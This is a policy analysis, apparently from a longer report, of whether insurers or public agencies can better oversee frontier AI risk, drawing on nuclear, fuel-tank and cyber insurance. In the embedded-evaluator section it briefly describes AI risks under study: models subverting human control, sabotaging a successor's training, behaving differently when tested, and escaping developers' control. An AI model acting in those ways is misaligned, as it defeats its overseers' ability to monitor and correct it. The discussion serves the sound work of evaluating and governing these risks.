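Nuclear liability law also makes it easier for victims to claim. Trout's 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes this liability as strict and exclusive. Exclusive liability means that victims can collect only through the operator, not from its suppliers, so insurers can concentrate on one company's conduct. The law also caps operators' total liability.

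American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, is the only private provider of liability insurance for US nuclear plants. Major nuclear accidents are too rare for ANI to set prices from past claims, as a car insurer does, so its underwriters model how an accident could happen. Specialised engineers also inspect the plants regularly and share their reports and recommendations with the operators. ANI has no competitor that could copy its findings.

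The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which competes with ANI for some other kinds of cover. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects its own plants and spreads good practice. An operator could not avoid these inspections without giving up its NEIL insurance.

INPO can be forceful. Trout cites the political scientist Joseph Rees's account of a power company that ignored INPO's warnings about one of its plants. INPO normally kept its findings private, but this time it shared the warnings with the company's board and the NRC. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

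As Trout argues from this story, private inspectors can have real power, but INPO used a public agency to get its way. The NRC licenses and inspects every plant and can order it to shut down, so a board that learned the NRC had seen INPO's warnings had much more to fear than a higher premium.

It is very hard to tell how much safety nuclear insurers have added. Every commercial reactor in the United States has both an insurer and a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so nobody can compare reactors that have only one. Comparing safety over time doesn't help much either. The insurance system was more than twenty years old when part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the NRC tightened its rules, and operators had just seen how much an accident could cost them. Any of these could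 have made the plants safer.

The accident also weakens the case for relying on an insurer's engineers alone, because liability insurers already covered the plant when it happened. Afterwards, the industry added something closer to the mutual monitoring that Trout hopes for among AI developers. Trout says insurance can't fully substitute for regulation. He lists the threat of government action among the conditions that made the industry's self-regulation work, along with peer pressure and the public's fragile trust in nuclear power.

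### Underground fuel tanks

Fuel tanks offer a better test of what insurers can do, because one state changed how it paid for leaks while its neighbours didn't. Steel tanks under petrol stations rust, and the leaking fuel can poison drinking water. In 1988 the federal government began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. They could buy it from an insurer or join a state fund that provided similar cover.

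Most states created such funds because private insurance was expensive and hard to find. Owners typically paid a flat $100 per tank per year, and a fuel tax covered the rest. A station with new fibreglass tanks paid the same as one with rusting steel tanks from the 1970s. Funds were supposed to require members to meet federal safety standards, but officials rarely enforced this because they wanted leaks cleaned up quickly, and refusing to pay could leave the fuel in the ground.

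By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Indiana's fund stayed solvent and continued unchanged. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used the difference between the states to estimate the effect of private insurance, with records from 1990 to 2003 on about 236,000 tanks.

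Private insurers based their premiums on the tank's age and construction. In one insurer's price list, $1 million of cover cost as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. For a typical station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, one insurer quoted $3,800 a year in 1997, another quoted $5,610, and a third refused to cover it.

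These prices were high enough to change what a sensible owner would do. For a station with three single-walled tanks that are 25 years old, replacing them now instead of next year would cut this year's premium by about $3,300. On Yin and colleagues' assumptions, doing the $100,000 job a year earlier would add about $2,700 in financing costs, so the owner would come out about $600 ahead. An owner in Illinois would pay the same $2,700 and save nothing on insurance. A double-walled replacement tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present-day value.

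Leaks became less common in all three states as owners replaced old tanks, but the fall was largest in Michigan:

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate. With about 26,000 sites, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. Clean-ups averaged $125,000 each, so Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs. Because of rounding, some of the falls differ slightly from those implied by the rates shown.

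Yin and colleagues then looked for the cause. The share of sites in use fell by about as much in Michigan (56 percentage points) as in Illinois (57). But the stations that closed in Michigan had been leakier than those that closed elsewhere, as one would expect if insurers charged more for bad tanks. This accounted for about half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois. The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout, which got rid of more of their tanks, especially the old ones, than stations in the other states did.

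Owners could also have been hiding leaks, since private insurers raised premiums after a leak and state funds didn't. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because hiding a leak could cost an owner $11,000 a day in penalties and the insurer could cancel the policy. Buyers also normally tested the ground before they bought a station, so they would probably find the leak anyway. Yin and colleagues concede they can't rule out this explanation completely.

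The $400 million estimate is uncertain because Michigan began with the most leaks and so had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites without any change in insurance, compared with the actual rate of 2.56. On that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks over the eight years instead of 3,200. That's still a large number, but the choice between two reasonable methods changes the estimate by more than a third.

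Michigan was also the only state in the study to make the change, so anything else that happened there after 1995, but not in neighbouring states, could partly explain the result. Yin and colleagues wanted others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds. Evidence on pollution insurance elsewhere is less consistent. Two studies from China, by Chen and others (2022) and Shi and others (2023), conflict.

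The Michigan study is good evidence that insurance with risk-based prices can prevent more accidents than insurance with flat prices. It doesn't measure insurers' net regulatory effect, because that would require a comparison with stations that had no insurance. The state funds had given owners cheap cover and little reason to prevent leaks, so private insurers achieved part of the improvement by undoing this moral hazard. Abraham and Schwarcz make the same point about insurance in general.

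Insurers also relied on public rules, and they got tank owners to comply earlier. The federal government had written safety standards for tanks, and existing tanks had until December 1998 to meet the ones on corrosion. Insurers often refused to cover tanks that fell short, even before the deadline. The number of stations in use dropped suddenly in Illinois in 1999, after the deadline had passed, but not in Michigan. Yin and colleagues infer that most of Michigan's substandard stations had already closed or improved.

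Insurance premiums may also work where public penalties fail. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther point out that a small company can escape a fine for a leak by going bankrupt, and that companies may ignore rules on managing their tanks. A premium avoids the first problem because the owner pays it before anything leaks. Owners couldn't easily avoid the premium, since the law required them to have cover and Michigan had closed the only alternative.

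### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Insurers did best where they could see the danger, knew how to reduce it, had customers who couldn't leave, and had public rules to build on. The table compares the three industries with frontier AI as of December 2026.

| Condition | Fuel tanks in Michigan | Nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can insurers see what makes a customer risky? | Yes, from the age and type of tank | Largely, through engineers' inspections | Poorly, through forms and outside scans | In part, through tests and the developer's own records |
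| Do they know which precautions work? | Yes | Largely | Somewhat, after about 20 years | For some everyday failures, but not for catastrophes |
| Does the danger stay much the same? | Yes | Mostly | No, because attackers adapt | No, because models and attackers both change |
| Must customers report accidents? | Yes, every leak | Yes, to the NRC | Only some kinds for most of the market's history | Only the most serious, and only in some places |
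| Must customers have cover? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do public officials enforce safety standards too? | Yes | Yes, with power to close a plant | Only in some industries | In Europe and, to a limited degree, some American states |

For insurers, AI agents that do routine office work could turn out to be more like fuel tanks than computer networks. Suppose one of Bexley's customers uses an agent to handle refunds. The insurer can find out whether the agent needs a person's approval to pay more than $500, just as it can find out whether a tank has one wall or two. It could charge more for an agent that can pay any amount without approval, even if it knew very little about the model inside. If refunds regularly went wrong, the insurer would also get enough claims to correct its prices.

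Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that AI can cause harm by accident, whereas cyberattacks are almost always deliberate. When a refund agent misreads invoices, no attacker is looking for a way around the insurer's precautions. But Schwarcz and Wolff expect past claims to be of little use outside narrow areas where companies have used AI for some time, because the technology is changing fast. Bexley could replace the model behind its refund agent in the middle of the policy year, whereas a steel tank stays the same until someone digs it up.

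AI agents also differ from fuel tanks in that many can fail at once, whereas a leak in one tank doesn't cause leaks in others. If Bexley's latest model starts to misread invoices, it may do so for every customer on the same day. The insurer could then be unable to pay all the claims, even if it had priced each customer's risk correctly. Cyber insurers had this problem with Windows and cloud services, and they dealt with it mainly by selling less cover.

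Nuclear power is the closer comparison for catastrophes, since an AI insurer would also have to set prices without a record of past disasters. ANI's engineers can study how a pump or valve might fail and how that would affect the reactor. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to work out how a particular model might escape its developer's control, or how much a safeguard would reduce the chance of that. Even excellent inspectors working for an AI insurer could therefore disagree about what to inspect.

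Like nuclear operators, frontier developers have an interest in preventing each other's disasters, but they may not want a rival's engineers to examine an unreleased model. Without an agency like the NRC, a mutual that found a dangerous model would have to rely on its own members to act. It could refuse to insure the developer, but the developer could still release the model unless the law required insurance.

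An insurance mandate could remove that way out, as it did for Michigan's tank owners. Insurers there could also check tanks against a federal safety standard. A mandate for frontier developers would start without such a standard, so insurers would have to decide themselves which models were too dangerous to cover.

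## Do insurers or public agencies learn and act faster on AI risk?

Supporters of insurance often argue that it can keep up with AI while laws can't. For that to be true, insurers must be able to change their terms quickly and know what terms to set. The history of cyber insurance, as CSIS tells it, supports the first claim much better than the second. Washington debated cybersecurity laws from the mid-1990s to the 2020s, and those that passed covered only narrow areas, such as health and financial data. CSIS therefore calls insurance the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology. But it also says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. Insurers could add a question to their application forms within a year, but they took far longer to learn which questions were worth asking.

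### How quickly each can act

Most policies last a year, so an insurer usually has to wait for renewal to change its terms. Suppose Bexley's policy starts in January, and in February researchers discover a new way to hijack its agent. The insurer can't insist on a fix until the following January unless the policy lets it reopen the terms. If an insurer's customers renew at different times of year, the average wait is six months. Weil's plan would shorten the wait by making insurers reassess a developer after any big change. Cyber insurers already warn customers about new weaknesses during the year, but customers can ignore the warnings.

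Insurers sometimes need official permission too. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state commissioners decided whether to approve them.

Statutes usually take longer to impose new requirements than an insurer that revises its terms once a year. Illinois's audit requirement starts about 18 months after the governor signed it, and the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months.

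But an agency that already has the necessary powers doesn't have to wait for a statute. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models.

Insurers can act just as abruptly. On March 5, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, they withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz. CSIS says this made the passage too great a financial risk for shipowners. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover, according to Trout.

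Refusing cover, raising a premium or banning a model takes much less knowledge than telling a company how to be safer.

Some dangers now develop faster than insurers can renegotiate a policy or agencies can write a new rule. According to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), attackers in 2018 took more than two years on average to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. In 2026 they take about 10 hours. Insurers or agencies could still impose a standing duty in advance, such as requiring companies to install critical fixes within a few hours of their release. The insurer or agency would have to choose a sensible duty, but only the company would have to react quickly.

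### What each can see

Insurers in other fields have taken a long time to choose sensible duties. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, but insurers did not found their crash-testing institute until 1959. AI insurers would have to learn much faster, and they have few claims to learn from.

Insurers could use lawsuits to estimate losses from AI. American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137 per cent in 2024–25, according to figures that CSIS cites. These cases show what people already sue over, such as copyright, but not what a new model might do. The Royal Gazette quotes Mr Scarratt, a Gallagher Re executive, asking whether insurers should estimate losses from lawsuits or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

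A third method is to write scenarios of how an accident could happen and estimate what each would cost. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, points out that cyber insurers used such scenarios before they had long records of claims. Zhu would base the price of insuring an AI agent largely on how much authority a company gives it. The same model may be fairly safe drafting letters for a person to check and much more dangerous controlling payments.

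Insurers have an advantage in learning about AI risk because they can compare thousands of businesses that use AI in different ways. As Trout argues in his essay for LawAI, they also have a reason to look for the safer ones, since underwriters make money by finding good customers. Munich Re already insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But CSIS finds that most insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist.

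Governments are better placed than insurers to learn about the most capable models. California, for example, receives confidential incident reports that insurers don't see. Governments also hold classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on April 13, 2026, while Anthropic was restricting the model to selected organisations. The institute found that Mythos Preview performed strongly at offensive hacking, and later found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well.

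The institute may still depend on developers' consent. Anthropic describes its work with the institute as part of a "partnership" with the British government. And Trout thinks almost all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry, not in governments or insurance companies.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic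 encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

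OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers or undermine their control, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that training rewards models for subverting human control, and check whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about doing so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

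Evaluators who work inside a developer can catch problems that tests of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a model might sabotage its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research says tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

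This is a serious problem for an insurer that tests Bexley's agent before selling a policy. The tests could show that the agent sometimes issues unauthorised refunds, but not that Bexley had lost control of an unreleased model.

None of the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI named in these announcements is an insurer. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover, and the insurers that sold it presumably asked questions first. But asking a developer questions gives an insurer much less access than six outside researchers have when they spend months in the developer's office.

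An insurer could make similar access a condition of cover, or pay a firm like METR to do the work, but it might not be able to afford much of it. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If a $2 billion catastrophe policy cost 6 to 10 per cent of its limit, as Trout estimates for smaller policies, the whole premium would be $120 million to $200 million. An insurer needs to spend much less than Anthropic, but it also has to set aside most of the premium for claims.

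Evaluators need more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed evaluators' expertise and the need for repeatable tests. Anthropic says that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an insurer could miss by reading only public documents. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in its private report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

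METR later judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a one-year policy would cover about as much progress on those tasks as a two-year policy did before, so an evaluation that an underwriter relied on in January would go out of date sooner.

Public officials couldn't see all of METR's evidence. A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the passages the company had removed from METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full version because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. A company would find it harder to refuse an agency with legal power to demand documents, such as the EU's AI Office.

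### Why Gallagher Re thinks insurers can't price the risk

Gallagher Re's June 2026 report starts from Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. Ed Pocock, who introduced the report for the firm, asks what happens to reinsurance when developers withhold their best models from the people insurers rely on to evaluate them.

That problem has eased a little because Anthropic has since released Fable 5, a public version of a later Mythos model, which an insurer can hire someone to test. The insurer still can't learn from such a test how the model behaves inside Anthropic, where it may have fewer safeguards.

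The report's criticism of benchmarks, standard tests that score models on fixed tasks, may prove more lasting. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re considers benchmarks useful for comparing models in controlled conditions but unfit for underwriting. Many models now get nearly full marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95 per cent on GPQA Diamond, an advanced science test, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test. Developers also increasingly train models on the test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

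Even an honest benchmark score is a poor measure of risk, because a model can answer science questions well and still misread a customer's instructions. Benchmarks also don't measure whether many customers' systems would fail at once, and no fixed set of questions can cover everything people might ask an agent to do.

Suppose two AI agents each perform 500 million tasks a year and score 95 per cent on the same benchmark. One causes a $2 million claim every 100 million tasks, and the other every 10 million. The insurer should expect $10 million of claims a year from the first and $100 million from the second, but it can't tell them apart by their scores. Gallagher Re would say that the insurer is pricing uncertainty rather than risk, because it can't estimate the odds. The firm warns that this "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both". The company with the safer agent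 would then pay more or get less coverage because the insurer couldn't tell that its agent was safer, and it would have little reason to improve the agent's safety further.

Better tests exist. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has an index that also scores how often a model invents facts. Running another of its indexes on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. That is trivial for a $15 million policy like Bexley's, but it could use up a small business's whole premium. Insurers could share the cost of testing a widely used model, but they would still have to examine the tools and permissions each business gives it.

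### Trout's reply

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell which frontier developers are safer, but argues that a government agency will too, because neither has much of the expertise.

He is right that both depend on the laboratories. The Commons committee couldn't see METR's full evidence, and insurers have had no better access. But governments and insurers lack different information. A British agency tested Mythos when few outsiders could, and two months later Gallagher Re complained that insurers' usual evaluators couldn't get access to it. Insurers probably know more about how ordinary businesses use agents. METR's arrangement also suggests that a mutual could send in a non-profit, instead of a rival's engineers, to inspect unreleased models.

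Trout also argues that even crude prices, such as Bexley's 3 cents a task, give developers a reason to deploy less AI. This seems right for harms that grow with use.

The argument is weaker for the catastrophes that concern Trout most. If the greatest danger comes from models that a developer hasn't released, a charge on customers' tasks does nothing to reduce it. Bexley could double its internal use of a dangerous new model without paying more. The insurer could also charge for internal use, but only if it could measure that use. And if the price depends only on the amount of use, insurers' expertise adds nothing, because a government could collect the same 3 cents as a tax.

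Finally, Trout relies on his finding that insurers price recognised dangers fairly well, which he bases on four case studies of nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism.

| Danger | Had insurers recognised it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core | Yes | Nuclear insurance has been profitable |
| The NotPetya and WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 | Yes, as a type of attack | Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of that year's premiums |
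| Deaths in a pandemic | Yes | Life insurers got through COVID-19 fairly well |
| Long lockdowns | No | Insurers lost heavily on policies covering interrupted business |
| A terrorist attack as large as September 11 | No | Insurers faced $32.5 billion of losses, having usually covered terrorism at no extra charge |

The nuclear case is the most impressive. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A US government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, a study of actual incidents found that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

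But the government's estimate dates from 1975, and the study of premiums came out two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so insurers may simply have raised their prices in response to the accident. Premiums also include profit and a margin for caution, so they can overstate an insurer's estimate of the risk. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, America's 95 or so reactors would have one about every four years, yet no American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. Either the plants became much safer or the premiums included a large margin.

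The cyber figures show that insurers charged enough overall, but not whether they could tell risky customers from safe ones. An insurer could charge $200,000 a year to each of 200 companies, where 100 are careful and expect $50,000 of claims each, and 100 are careless and expect $150,000 each. It would collect $40 million and expect to pay out $20 million, or 50 per cent of premiums, which is in the middle of the 40 to 60 per cent range that Trout describes as a normal target. But no company would lower its premium by becoming more careful. Trout concedes that the overall figures reveal little about how insurers priced individual customers, and that cyber insurers also stayed profitable by excluding many catastrophes.

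Cyber insurers' big losses in 2020 and 2021 are harder for Trout's theory to explain. He blames them on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on less secure computers, so he counts them as a failure to foresee lockdowns. But Schwarcz and Wolff report that unexpected ransomware claims were already arriving in 2019. Insurers knew about ransomware by then and still charged too little for it. If every such mistake counts as a failure to imagine a danger, no evidence could show that insurers misprice dangers they recognise.

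Recognizing a risk sometimes helps insurers act before losses occur. In the 1990s, after many warnings that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, insurers excluded the resulting losses from coverage and pressed customers to repair their systems. Insurers knew the date and the fault, and customers knew what to fix. AI insurers have also heard many warnings, including that models could escape their developers' control, but they don't know when that might happen, how much it would cost or which repair to ask for.

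## Who has a reason to go easy on AI developers?

An enforcer may understand a danger and still not want to upset the developer responsible for it. How strict the enforcer is depends partly on what it would lose by being lenient.

### Public agencies

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. It can happen without bribes, because officials get much of their information from companies and meet company staff far more often than they meet the people an accident might hurt.

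American offshore drilling is a well-known example of regulators having reasons to go easy on an industry. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that a federal inspector had examined four of a company's oil platforms while negotiating for a job there. Other employees in the same office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from oil and gas companies. Their agency, the Minerals Management Service, also collected royalties from the industry, so it had a financial reason to keep the oil flowing. The government broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon disaster that year.

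The evidence about AI is more ambiguous. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September 2026 and later signed a safety accord with leading AI executives. They describe the response from industry and the White House as voluntary. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Company influence might explain this, but politicians who sincerely thought regulation would hold back a valuable industry would have done the same.

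The government was also strict in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Officials with that much discretion could favour one developer over its rivals, which would be a problem even if they were strict on average.

One clear advantage of an agency over a private enforcer is that a developer can't replace it. Developers pay for New York's new AI office, but they can't take their fees to a more lenient one, as they could if private verifiers were competing for their business.

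### How independent verification would work

Under Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets", the government would choose the safety outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of several licensed private regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcomes, and the government would check their results.

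Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system of "private governance", in which a developer that met a private body's standards would get some protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Weil reports that Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), turned Ball's proposal into model legislation.

California's SB 813 was initially close to Ball's version. In April 2025, the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could prove otherwise.

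The bill was still before the Assembly in July 2026, when Weil wrote that it had failed. Both houses approved a much weaker version on August 30, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the immunity nor the presumption. Courts may consider an audit as evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving one. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but their employers would benefit from easy ones.

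A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not check whether a company's controls comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said they would fragment AI rules further. OpenAI's support committed it to little, since SB 813 doesn't require it to hire anyone, but the company also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

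California may yet make verification compulsory. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on November 18 for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations.

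In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for "very large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $5 billion (PolicyRisk, *HR9925*). Bexley, with revenue of $1 billion, would fall below that threshold. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By September 17, none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

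| Measure | Latest known status | Who licenses or approves verifiers | Why a developer would hire one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees in September 2026 | US Commerce Department | The law would require it for very large developers |
| California's SB 813 | Law since September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | A court may consider the audit as evidence |
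| Connecticut's Public Act 26-100 | Law since June 2026; pilot starts in July 2027 | Department of Consumer Protection | Verification carries weight as evidence in lawsuits |
| Ohio's HB 628 | In committee in August 2026 | Attorney general | Courts would presume that the developer isn't liable |

Connecticut's pilot is closest to the original idea that the state should choose the outcomes and let verifiers decide how to test for them. CSIS reports that the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

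Ohio's bill offers developers far more. Suppose Bexley's agent injures a hospital patient through a failure that an IVO had checked for. The patient could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that Bexley had committed intentional misconduct, misled the IVO about something important or hidden a serious risk that it discovered later. Evidence of carelessness wouldn't be enough. A lenient IVO could therefore leave the patient injured by an unsafe product and unable to win a lawsuit.

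### The credit-rating problem

Weil's main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. He compares IVOs to credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage securities could shop around for the best grade, and an agency that was too strict lost business to its rivals.

Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $2 million a year from each of five developers, including Bexley. It finds a serious weakness at Bexley, which will go to a rival if the verifier refuses to certify it. Refusing would reduce the verifier's annual profit from $10 million to $8 million. If it certifies Bexley anyway, it keeps the $10 million unless the government finds out and revokes its licence. Financially, it does better by certifying Bexley whenever the chance of losing its licence is below 20 per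 cent. If Bexley were its only client, refusing would eliminate all its profit, so it would do better by certifying Bexley even if it was very likely to be caught.

Supporters of IVOs rely heavily on the threat that a verifier could lose its licence. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves unreliable. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that verifiers would also want a good reputation, because no developer would choose one known to be slow or incompetent. But developers would also have little reason to choose a verifier known for refusing certificates, so competition might make verifiers quick, competent and cheap without making them strict.

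Weil responds that the government could tell which verifiers were too lenient only if it had experts who could question their technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful companies. With such experts, he argues, it would need private verifiers much less.

That probably goes too far. An agency that repeated a tenth of a verifier's tests would need far fewer experts than one that did all the testing, and it might still catch enough bad work to make leniency unprofitable. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the federal licensing body $100 million a year, which could pay for a lot of checking. The harder problem may be a shortage of verifiers. If only two were good enough to test frontier models, officials might hesitate to close one of them.

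Revoking a verifier's licence also works better for some dangers than for others. If a verifier repeatedly passes agents that issue unauthorised refunds, complaints will soon expose it. But an epidemic could be the first evidence that it wrongly passed a model that can help someone make a pathogen. To catch that mistake in time, officials would have to repeat the verifier's tests before the model is released.

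CSIS replies to Weil that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas IVOs would hold public licences. But the Securities and Exchange Commission had decided since 1975 which agencies' ratings counted under certain federal rules, and in 2006 Congress gave it power to revoke their registration. Official recognition didn't stop the agencies from giving high grades to bad mortgage securities. How closely the government examines a verifier's work matters more than whether the verifier has a licence.

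CSIS also notes that Connecticut's law and Ohio's bill bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in, or working for, the companies they check. California prohibits fees that depend on the result of an assessment. These rules prevent a verifier from being paid extra for a pass, but Bexley could still hire a different verifier next year. Weil blames this kind of pressure, the threat of losing a client, for lenient credit ratings. A government could remove it by assigning verifiers to developers, but verifiers would then no longer compete for business.

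### Electrical goods and crash tests

Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and other products. Manufacturers pay for the tests, yet the UL mark has a good reputation. Weil thinks UL's history supports the case for insurers instead. The fire insurers who first backed UL would have lost money if it had approved dangerous equipment, and he argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to them.

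Weil attributes UL's success since then to its customers. The person who buys a toaster is usually the person whose house it might burn down, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. But frontier AI can hurt people who never chose to use it. If Bexley's agent attacks another company's computers, Bexley's customers may lose nothing and may not care how well anyone tested the agent.

For AI, Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. Among other things, it rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them, but the driver's insurer may have to pay for the injury, so it wants accurate ratings.

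The example is good evidence that insurers will pay for honest tests on behalf of outsiders. But the institute tests carmakers, and the insurers' customers are drivers, so an insurer doesn't lose a customer when a carmaker gets a bad rating. Similarly, fire insurers covered buildings, while the early UL tested equipment that other companies had made.

An insurer that covered Bexley itself would have a reason to go easy on it, because a bad assessment could cost the insurer Bexley's premium. A laboratory funded by the insurers of banks and hospitals would be closer to the crash-test institute. It could test Bexley's agent without worrying about losing Bexley's business, and it would have good reason to be strict about failures that hurt banks and hospitals. However, Bexley would have less reason to let this laboratory examine an unreleased model than to let its own insurer do so.

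Insurers can also give public officials a reason not to be lenient. CSIS notes that insurers grade how strictly American communities enforce fire and building codes, and set premiums accordingly. A town that let builders ignore the code could therefore raise its residents' insurance bills.

### When an insurer would be lenient

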